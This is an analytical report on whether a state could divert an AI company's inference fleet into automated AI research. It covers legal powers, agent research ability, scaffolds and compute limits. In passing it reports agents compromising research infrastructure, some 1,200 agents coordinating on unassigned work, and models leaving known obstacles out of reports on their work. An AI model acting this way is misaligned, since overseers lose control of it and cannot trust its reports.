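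Agents also need somewhere to run the code they write. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated software environments for training. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions, but reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A fleet designed to answer chatbot questions may have too few such environments for hundreds of thousands of agents, even if its chips can generate enough tokens to run them.

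### What a state could take

The simplest way for a government to get a tenth of a fleet is to buy it. At list prices, the trillion tokens would cost about $10 million a day, or less than $4 billion a year. The company might refuse to turn away its other customers, but in the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defense ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The revoked executive order on reporting large training runs relied on the same act. The priority power would cover an order for a large block of inference fairly well, because the company already sells that service. Taking control of the data centers would be harder to justify, and a company that fought the order in court could make the project public.

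China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it orders a mobilization. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work. A mobilization order would attract attention, so a government that wanted secrecy would more likely pressure the companies informally.

A government that seized a data center could end up with idle chips, because controlling the chips does not give it control of the model. The data center may belong to a cloud provider that rents it to the developer, and the developer may keep the weights encrypted. The government would do better to have the developer run the agents on its behalf. This requires no transfer of weights and keeps the engineers who know the system, but more people would know about the project.

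The switch could be quick if the developer helped. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. Those chips were already doing research, so moving chips away from paying customers might take longer.

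A state could run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on any suitable chips it owns or rents, without needing a developer's consent or trade secrets. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. They also note that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. On that trend, a model four months behind would manage tasks only about 40 percent as long as those the best closed models can handle. The gap to a company's best internal system is probably wider, because companies use new models themselves before releasing them. A state relying on open weights might also need more attempts per task, and would then get fewer useful researchers from the same number of tokens.

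## Whether current models can do the research

All these estimates assume the agents can do a researcher's job. Current models handle some parts of that job much better than others, and the main divide is between execution and judgment. Execution means carrying out a task someone has already defined, such as fixing code or launching a training run. Judgment means choosing the question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and recognizing when an approach has failed.

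### Two questions without published answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, reports the most direct test of judgment, using a method it calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished studies, then asked one or more of that study's authors to grade the resulting paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

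Both studies were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One examined the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for AI chips, its own virtual computer and open access to the web. Each could also start subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewing tools. The agents had a five-day deadline, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six days after both agents turned in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rejected.

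The graders rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that the experiments did not support. For the second paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

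The agents were much better at execution. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent on the personas study had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later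 made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

They also lost track of instructions, including the page limit, and left most of their money unspent. R&D World puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235. They therefore did not fail for lack of inference, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped. Extra reasoning did help up to a point, since earlier trial runs without it produced papers too weak to send to the graders.

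Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new, so the failure occurred with models from more than one company.

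Two questions are a very small sample, and there were only five attempts even counting the trial runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

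OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a state could start with better agents than the ones in the test. It is also unclear how much the result matters for building stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development requires this kind of open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on a known metric.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

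Company data cover far more tasks, but most of those tasks are narrower. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The averages don't show how widely results differ between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's published figures with two more from a Russian account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

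| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents succeed least often at the work a diverted fleet would need most, since its growth would depend on faster inference code and more environments for reinforcement learning. They failed at about three quarters of OpenAI's inference-coding tasks. They may do better when someone isolates one small calculation and asks only for a faster version, because a program can then check the answer. Changing a company's whole serving system without breaking it is harder.

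OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could explain part of the rise in the success rate since March. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rate would go up even with the same model. They may also have become more ambitious, which would push the rate down. This is plausible too, because OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often.

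According to the September report, OpenAI measures success with an AI classifier that reads the record of a session and judges whether the agent succeeded. The published rates leave out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, so people still choose the tasks.

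OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up very little of the text. This fits the company's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but it doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because plans are short compared with code.

Anthropic reports that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26 percent is not an independent measurement. Even so, the increase over six months suggests that people are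 handing over larger pieces of work.

The strongest sign that this work matters is that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

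METR's estimate is based on tasks whose results are easy to check and may overstate the improvement in other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

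### Research tasks that a program can score

Agents come closest to independent research when a program can score each attempt. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues, gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve it by further training. A program then tests the resulting model on sets of questions. The middle reading of the breakout route allows this kind of work.

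GPT-5.5 also showed poor judgment in a small way on this benchmark. It sometimes stopped before the time ran out, and a person had to tell it to continue each time, according to a note on the leaderboard. Kirgis and colleagues connect this to their own agents' unused budgets. They suggest that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and so misjudge how much an agent could do in the same time. A scaffold can restart an agent automatically, so this particular weakness would hardly hinder a state.

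In another 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues had agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong training, a problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for people who may someday have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The agents looked for ways to improve the stronger model's performance. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among those in which agents beat people, although the human comparison was limited in scope. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, agents also beat a human baseline at quickly training a small GPT-2-class model.

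These results show that agents can improve training methods when someone gives them a goal and a way to score progress. They are weaker evidence about whether agents would choose worthwhile goals themselves. Improving methods toward a given goal might be enough for a state to prepare the next training run, because "train a model of this quality with less computation" is a goal whose progress can be scored.

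OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This would be a useful case because Luna is a real product. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, does not mention Sol's contribution. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions Sol made.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026 and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as an effect equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Critical, the level above, meant a model capable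 of fully automated AI research or of a sustained, roughly fivefold acceleration.

The rating draws on five kinds of test. The model had to find out why past OpenAI experiments failed, write faster code for one of the company's chips, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an existing model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. In each test, a person has already defined the problem. Mowshowitz calls the jump in the small-model training test huge, but he thinks the tests are adequate only when combined with experience of using the model internally. A High rating is good evidence that a model can carry out defined tasks well, but little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra would avoid the mistakes that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

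In a survey of OpenAI researchers reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This is close to the 2025 definition of High, and it explains why a state would want such agents even if they could not run a project alone.

### Where the central ideas came from

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped implement those ideas.

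The answers for GPT-6.2 Astra were less clear. Pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

These are recollections, and people may overrate their own part or forget where a suggestion came from. Even so, the shift happened between two releases about two months apart, in the area that matters most for a new generation of models. One pretraining researcher believed he still had the better sense of which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

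Other complaints from OpenAI's researchers resemble the failures in the shadow evaluations. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card says that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher with a few agents may notice such an omission, but a government official reading summaries from thousands of agents probably would not.

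### Whether numbers can make up for quality

A state with a large fleet might try to compensate for weak judgment by running more agents. This works well when a program can recognize success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 46 percent of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.46)ⁿ

or about 91 percent for four attempts and 99 percent for eight. Repetition helps even more when tasks build on one another. An agent that tried each of ten such tasks once would complete the whole chain about once in 2,400 projects. With eight attempts at each task and a perfect check, it would complete about 93 percent of them.

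The real benefit would be smaller because OpenAI's 46 percent is an average over many tasks, and agents may fail some of them almost every time, no matter how many copies try.

Open-ended research also lacks a perfect check. Suppose a fleet produces 10,000 research ideas, of which 100 are good, and an AI reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. The reviewer would accept 90 good ideas and 990 bad ones, so one accepted idea in twelve would be worth pursuing. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many good ideas, but the proportion of accepted ideas that are good would stay the same. A second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise that proportion to about 45 percent, but copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

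The shadow evaluations don't show whether AI reviewers can judge research accurately. The agents' own reviewers correctly rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that opinion too much weight. If AI reviewers can recognize good research, a state could cheaply make up for the agents' poor judgment by running many attempts and having reviewers pick the best. At about $1,200 per attempt, the model use for a thousand attempts at one question would cost $1.2 million, and the state would need only one success. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers could use a reliable reviewer to train models to do better research through reinforcement learning.

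Human peer review would not solve the problem at that scale. When the NeurIPS organizers had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. One of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. With selection this noisy, anyone who submits enough weak papers will get some accepted.

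Duplicated work further reduces the value of running many copies. Economists often allow for it by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much progress. At 0.25, they produce only about three times as much. The right power for copies of one model is uncertain. Copies can share results instantly, which should reduce duplication, but their shared habits of judgment should increase it. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, which suggests that a thousand copies would begin with much the same obvious ideas. Assigning them different directions would itself take judgment.

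Problems that researchers must solve in sequence are harder to divide. Suppose a project requires ten experiments, each with two possible results, and each result determines the next experiment. One team would run ten experiments in a row. A fleet could save time by running every possible experiment at once, but that would take 1,023 experiments, and a twenty-step project would take more than a million. Often even this would be impossible, because the next experiment uses something that the last one produced, such as a trained model.

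A single excellent researcher may also be worth very many average ones. If the quality of agents' ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. A state would need about 450 agent ideas to match the typical idea of a researcher three standard deviations above the agents' average, and more than 500 million to match that of a researcher six above. If unusually good ideas are more common than a bell curve implies, generating more ideas helps more. Either way, the state gains only if someone can pick out the best idea.

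The companies' experience so far suggests that results grow much more slowly than agent labor. The running time of OpenAI's agents per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026. The company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's own index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, and some recent research has not yet reached a finished model, so the comparison may understate what the extra agents achieved. At Anthropic, employees using the latest internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company's progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

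People can supply some of the missing judgment, and a state might need fewer of them than the number of agents suggests. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. At that ratio, about 625 people could direct the 10,000 agents in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration. A state with the cooperation of a leading AI company could find that many researchers. Some of them would have to spend their time watching for agents coordinating on work that nobody assigned, which the July 2026 incident with about 1,200 OpenAI agents showed a large group can do.

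## What fixed models gain from longer reasoning and better scaffolds

A state might also get better research from its agents by using the same model differently, which is the only kind of improvement the strict reading of the route allows. Several groups have measured gains from this on recent models, some of them large, but the gains depend heavily on whether a program can check the result.

### Longer chains of reasoning

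A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more computation in total, and later steps can build on earlier ones. Researchers first got this effect by asking models to work "step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found a way to compare such techniques with larger training runs. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as

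C′ / C

where C is the computation used to train a model, and C′ is the computation it would take to train a model that gets the same score without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times more training would have. They put the gain from chain of thought at more than 9 on many benchmarks, for about ten times the inference. LATS, an agent that uses memory and can learn from its mistakes, gained more than 10 on a coding test, for about 80 times the inference. Other techniques in their survey, such as teaching a model to use a search engine, required some fine-tuning and so fall outside the strict reading.

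Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. They warned that the gains often apply to only one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with everything. They also warned that nobody knew how large the combined gain from several techniques would be.

A state that starts with a current model cannot get the gain from chain-of-thought prompting again, because developers have since trained models to reason this way by default. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, trace a path from chain-of-thought prompting to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They describe a recurring pattern in which people build a system around a model and developers later train a model to do the same job without that system. A state that kept its model's weights fixed could build such systems but could not train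 a model to replace them.

Current models can reason for longer than they usually do. Ord reports that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. If that rate held for another factor of ten, 100 times more inference would match 9 to 100 times more pretraining, though gains often level off in about that range. A state can also divide inference unevenly, giving one important problem a thousand times the usual amount, whereas a larger training run raises the cost of everything at once.

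### Many attempts and a checker

Another way to use inference compute is to try the same problem many times, as in the earlier example of agents with a 46 percent success rate. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, even for much harder problems. For a model that succeeds one time in a hundred, that chance is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 95 percent with 300. A large fleet could therefore solve problems that its model nearly always fails, as long as there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

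Without a checker, choosing one of the answers at random succeeds with the same probability p as a single attempt, however many attempts there are. Taking the most common answer works better if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make this method more likely to choose it.

An imperfect checker helps least on the hardest problems. A checker might accept every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99 percent of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right one time in a thousand, only 9 percent are. The state would most want to make thousands of attempts at problems the model rarely solves, and for those even a 1 percent error rate is far too high.

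The formula is also wrong when attempts fail for the same reason. If a model solves a third of the problems in a set every time and never solves the others, its average success rate is one third. The formula predicts a score of 98 percent after ten attempts, but the true score stays at 33 percent.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a pattern between these extremes in 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Further attempts helped less and less, and 100 more would not have let GPT-5 solve many more problems. Even the combined runs of many 2025 models would probably have solved less than 70 percent of the set.

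### The Erdős problems

A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has a nearly perfect checker. The test contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. The checking program also blocks tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. A fleet would need similar protection, since thousands of agents searching for anything a checker accepts may well find its flaws.

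Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with the same scaffold and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the result depended on the weights as well as on the inference.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. These raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, so the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. These averages overstate the increase, because some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again. One of the three later conjectures also needed only a slightly larger budget, since Astra had already disproved it in the original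 run for $405.

Repeated attempts mostly solved the same conjectures again. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. If its 14 successes had fallen at random among all these attempts, they would have covered about 13 different conjectures instead of five. The comparison is rough because the attempts had different budgets, but it suggests that the conjectures differ greatly in how hard they are for Astra.

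Astra made only two to five attempts at each of the other conjectures, so its failures don't show that it can't solve them. If each attempt at a conjecture has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts at $300 each would probably solve it for $90,000, which a state could easily afford. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same odds of solving it would cost $90 million. Nobody has made enough attempts to tell these cases apart, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with spending.

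Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures as of October 29, 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. This total doesn't measure how much one fixed model can gain, because it combines results from solvers with different methods and budgets.

### Search over programs

When a model's attempts are independent, later ones don't build on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, lets a model improve on its own best results. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The scaffold shows Gemini models some of the better programs so far, with their scores, and prompts them for changes. It then runs and scores the changed programs and uses the best in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve fits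 the strict reading because, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, it makes its discoveries entirely at inference time.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method. They also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

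AlphaEvolve's engineering results are more relevant to a research fleet. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that better scheduling recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A kernel is a small program that runs one calculation on a chip, and these figures imply that this one accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. A state would need many such discoveries to enlarge its workforce noticeably. But it would have to make each discovery only once, because a faster kernel keeps saving time after the search ends.

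The search still works better with stronger models, as Novikov and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

AlphaEvolve also depends on human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Scoring can also be slow. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on one chip. At that pace, a series of improvements that each build on the last can advance fewer than five steps a day, however many copies of the model are available.

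### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

A state could also have agents search for a better scaffold, which might then improve all their later work. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with frozen models. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does a task and another that rewrites the whole program, including the rewriting part. The experiment starts with a very simple hyperagent, which produces modified versions of itself. The researchers' software tests these versions and stores them in an archive. It then picks parents for the next round from the archive, favoring those with high scores.

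On Polyglot, a coding benchmark, 80 rounds of changes roughly tripled the score without retraining, from 0.084 to 0.267, but the best agents still failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. An older system with a fixed, human-designed procedure for choosing changes had reached 0.307, so letting agents rewrite that procedure brought no clear benefit on coding.

The benefit was clearer on other tasks. When agents designed rewards for training a simulated robot, the full system scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 for a version that could not change the part of itself that does the rewriting. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so part of the increase came from learning the format. A better baseline is the 0.630 scored by an existing AI reviewer.

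Some of what the agents learned carried over to a new task. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks produced a gain of 0.630 in 50 rounds when they were moved to grading olympiad mathematics. The original starting agents gained nothing, here too because of a formatting failure, so part of the transferred agents' advantage may come from an ability to fix such problems. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

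### One model in two scaffolds

The largest scaffold effect so far was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, or "harnesses". The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table gives scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

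| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference to Astra's score with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games it solved with both, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. If research work showed the same saving, a fleet could run about twice as many agents.

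However, a state may not be able to repeat this gain. Much of it came from keeping the model's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it, and a commercial fleet's scaffolds probably do that already. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the same change for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and tripled its score. Newer weights made a bigger difference than this change did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Sol's score on the Standard harness as 7.8 percent, about an eighth of Astra's on the same harness.

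Elaborate scaffolds don't always help. The agents in the Erdős test could delegate to subagents, keep a persistent memory and search a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither this scaffold nor the library improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools.

### The recurring cost

Heavy inference leaves compute for fewer agents, and every task requires the extra inference again, so training a better model can soon take less compute overall. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a training run ten times larger would take 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. If all of those chips ran a scaffold that needed 80 times more inference for a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, the extra inference would use as much computation in about four days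 as training the better model. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for training, because the better model would probably be larger and need more compute to run, and inference chips may lack the fast links that training needs. Still, a state that kept using the scaffold for months would be doing so mainly to avoid a training run that rivals might notice.

The state could limit how much compute it uses by saving heavy inference for questions whose answers it can reuse, such as how to write a faster kernel. Long reasoning would be less worthwhile for everyday decisions, because the state would have to spend the compute again each time.

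### General ability or better scores

Of these results, the ARC-AGI-3 scores look most like a general gain, because the games were unfamiliar and Astra had to discover their goals. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. But ARC Prize says the test is narrow in scope, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Research rarely gives feedback as prompt and reliable as the feedback in these games.

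The Erdős solutions are real mathematics, but Bloom chose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Predicting conference decisions is the only one of these tests without an objective answer. The best hyperagents beat the existing AI reviewer on it by about 8 points, but the human decisions they were learning to match are inconsistent. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks with verifiable solutions.

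These experiments show that a model with fixed weights can do more on problems a program can check than it does in ordinary use. None of them shows a general rise in research ability, but such a gain could have gone unnoticed because researchers have few ways to score other kinds of work.

A state might alarm its rivals even without a general gain in AI capability. A program can test an attack on a copy of the target's software, so a fleet of AI copies could search for cyberweapons much as AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms. The search would be less useful against systems that the state could not copy accurately. It would also do little to help develop a defense against nuclear missiles, because the state would have to build and test the hardware outside the data center.

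## Whether experiments and diminishing returns stop the loop

AI research needs almost no testing outside the data center, but its tests run on the same kind of chips as the AI agents doing the research. Researchers can rarely show by argument alone that a new training method works, so they train one small model with the change and one without it and compare the two. They often repeat the comparison with larger models, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, as opposed to the computing power used to run the AI agents.

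### Agents and experiments on the same chips

AI companies use far more computing power for experiments than for training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the other 90 percent went into training that did not directly produce the weights of any public product.

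Agents have since come to use a larger share of research compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share it devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still think that companies' research spending on inference is much smaller than their spending on either staff or experiments, though they found no data on this.

A company can buy more chips for its agents, but a state with a fixed fleet has to take them away from experiments. How it should divide them depends on what each contributes. An automatically generated summary of a post by Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, mentions a company-based estimate that gives experiment compute a weight of about two thirds. Suppose X chips run experiments and N chips run agents. In the simplest formula economists use for two inputs, research effort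 is then proportional to

X^(2/3) × N^(1/3)

Research output is highest when experiments get two thirds of the chips. If a state took a tenth of OpenAI's inference fleet, about 48,000 H100s, that split would leave 16,000 for agents. The token-based estimates of 200,000 to 2 million researchers would fall to between 67,000 and 670,000, and the cost-based estimate of 17,500 agent-workdays would fall to about 5,800. If the state instead gave nine tenths of the chips to agents, it would do only about 40 percent as much research.

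By the same formula, if faster inference code let the state run twice as many agents while experiments stayed the same, research effort would rise by only 26 percent.

### Nine hundred times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much labor.

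Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Together they guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

| Researcher | Speed of one major project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 30 years' worth in 10 |
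| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months, 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

These speedups imply steeply diminishing returns to labor. If the rate of progress is proportional to labor raised to a fixed power, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor implies a power of 0.10, and a twentyfold speedup implies 0.44. Doubling the number of agents would then make progress only 7 to 36 percent faster. Researcher 4 expected the speedup to fade from tenfold at first to about threefold over ten years' worth of progress, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

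The researchers disagreed most about how much more could be learned from the same experiments with extra labor. Estimates of the benefit from eliminating bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold. One researcher counted misguided questions as bugs because they lead to uninformative experiments. Estimates for running experiments at smaller sizes wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, whereas researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered.

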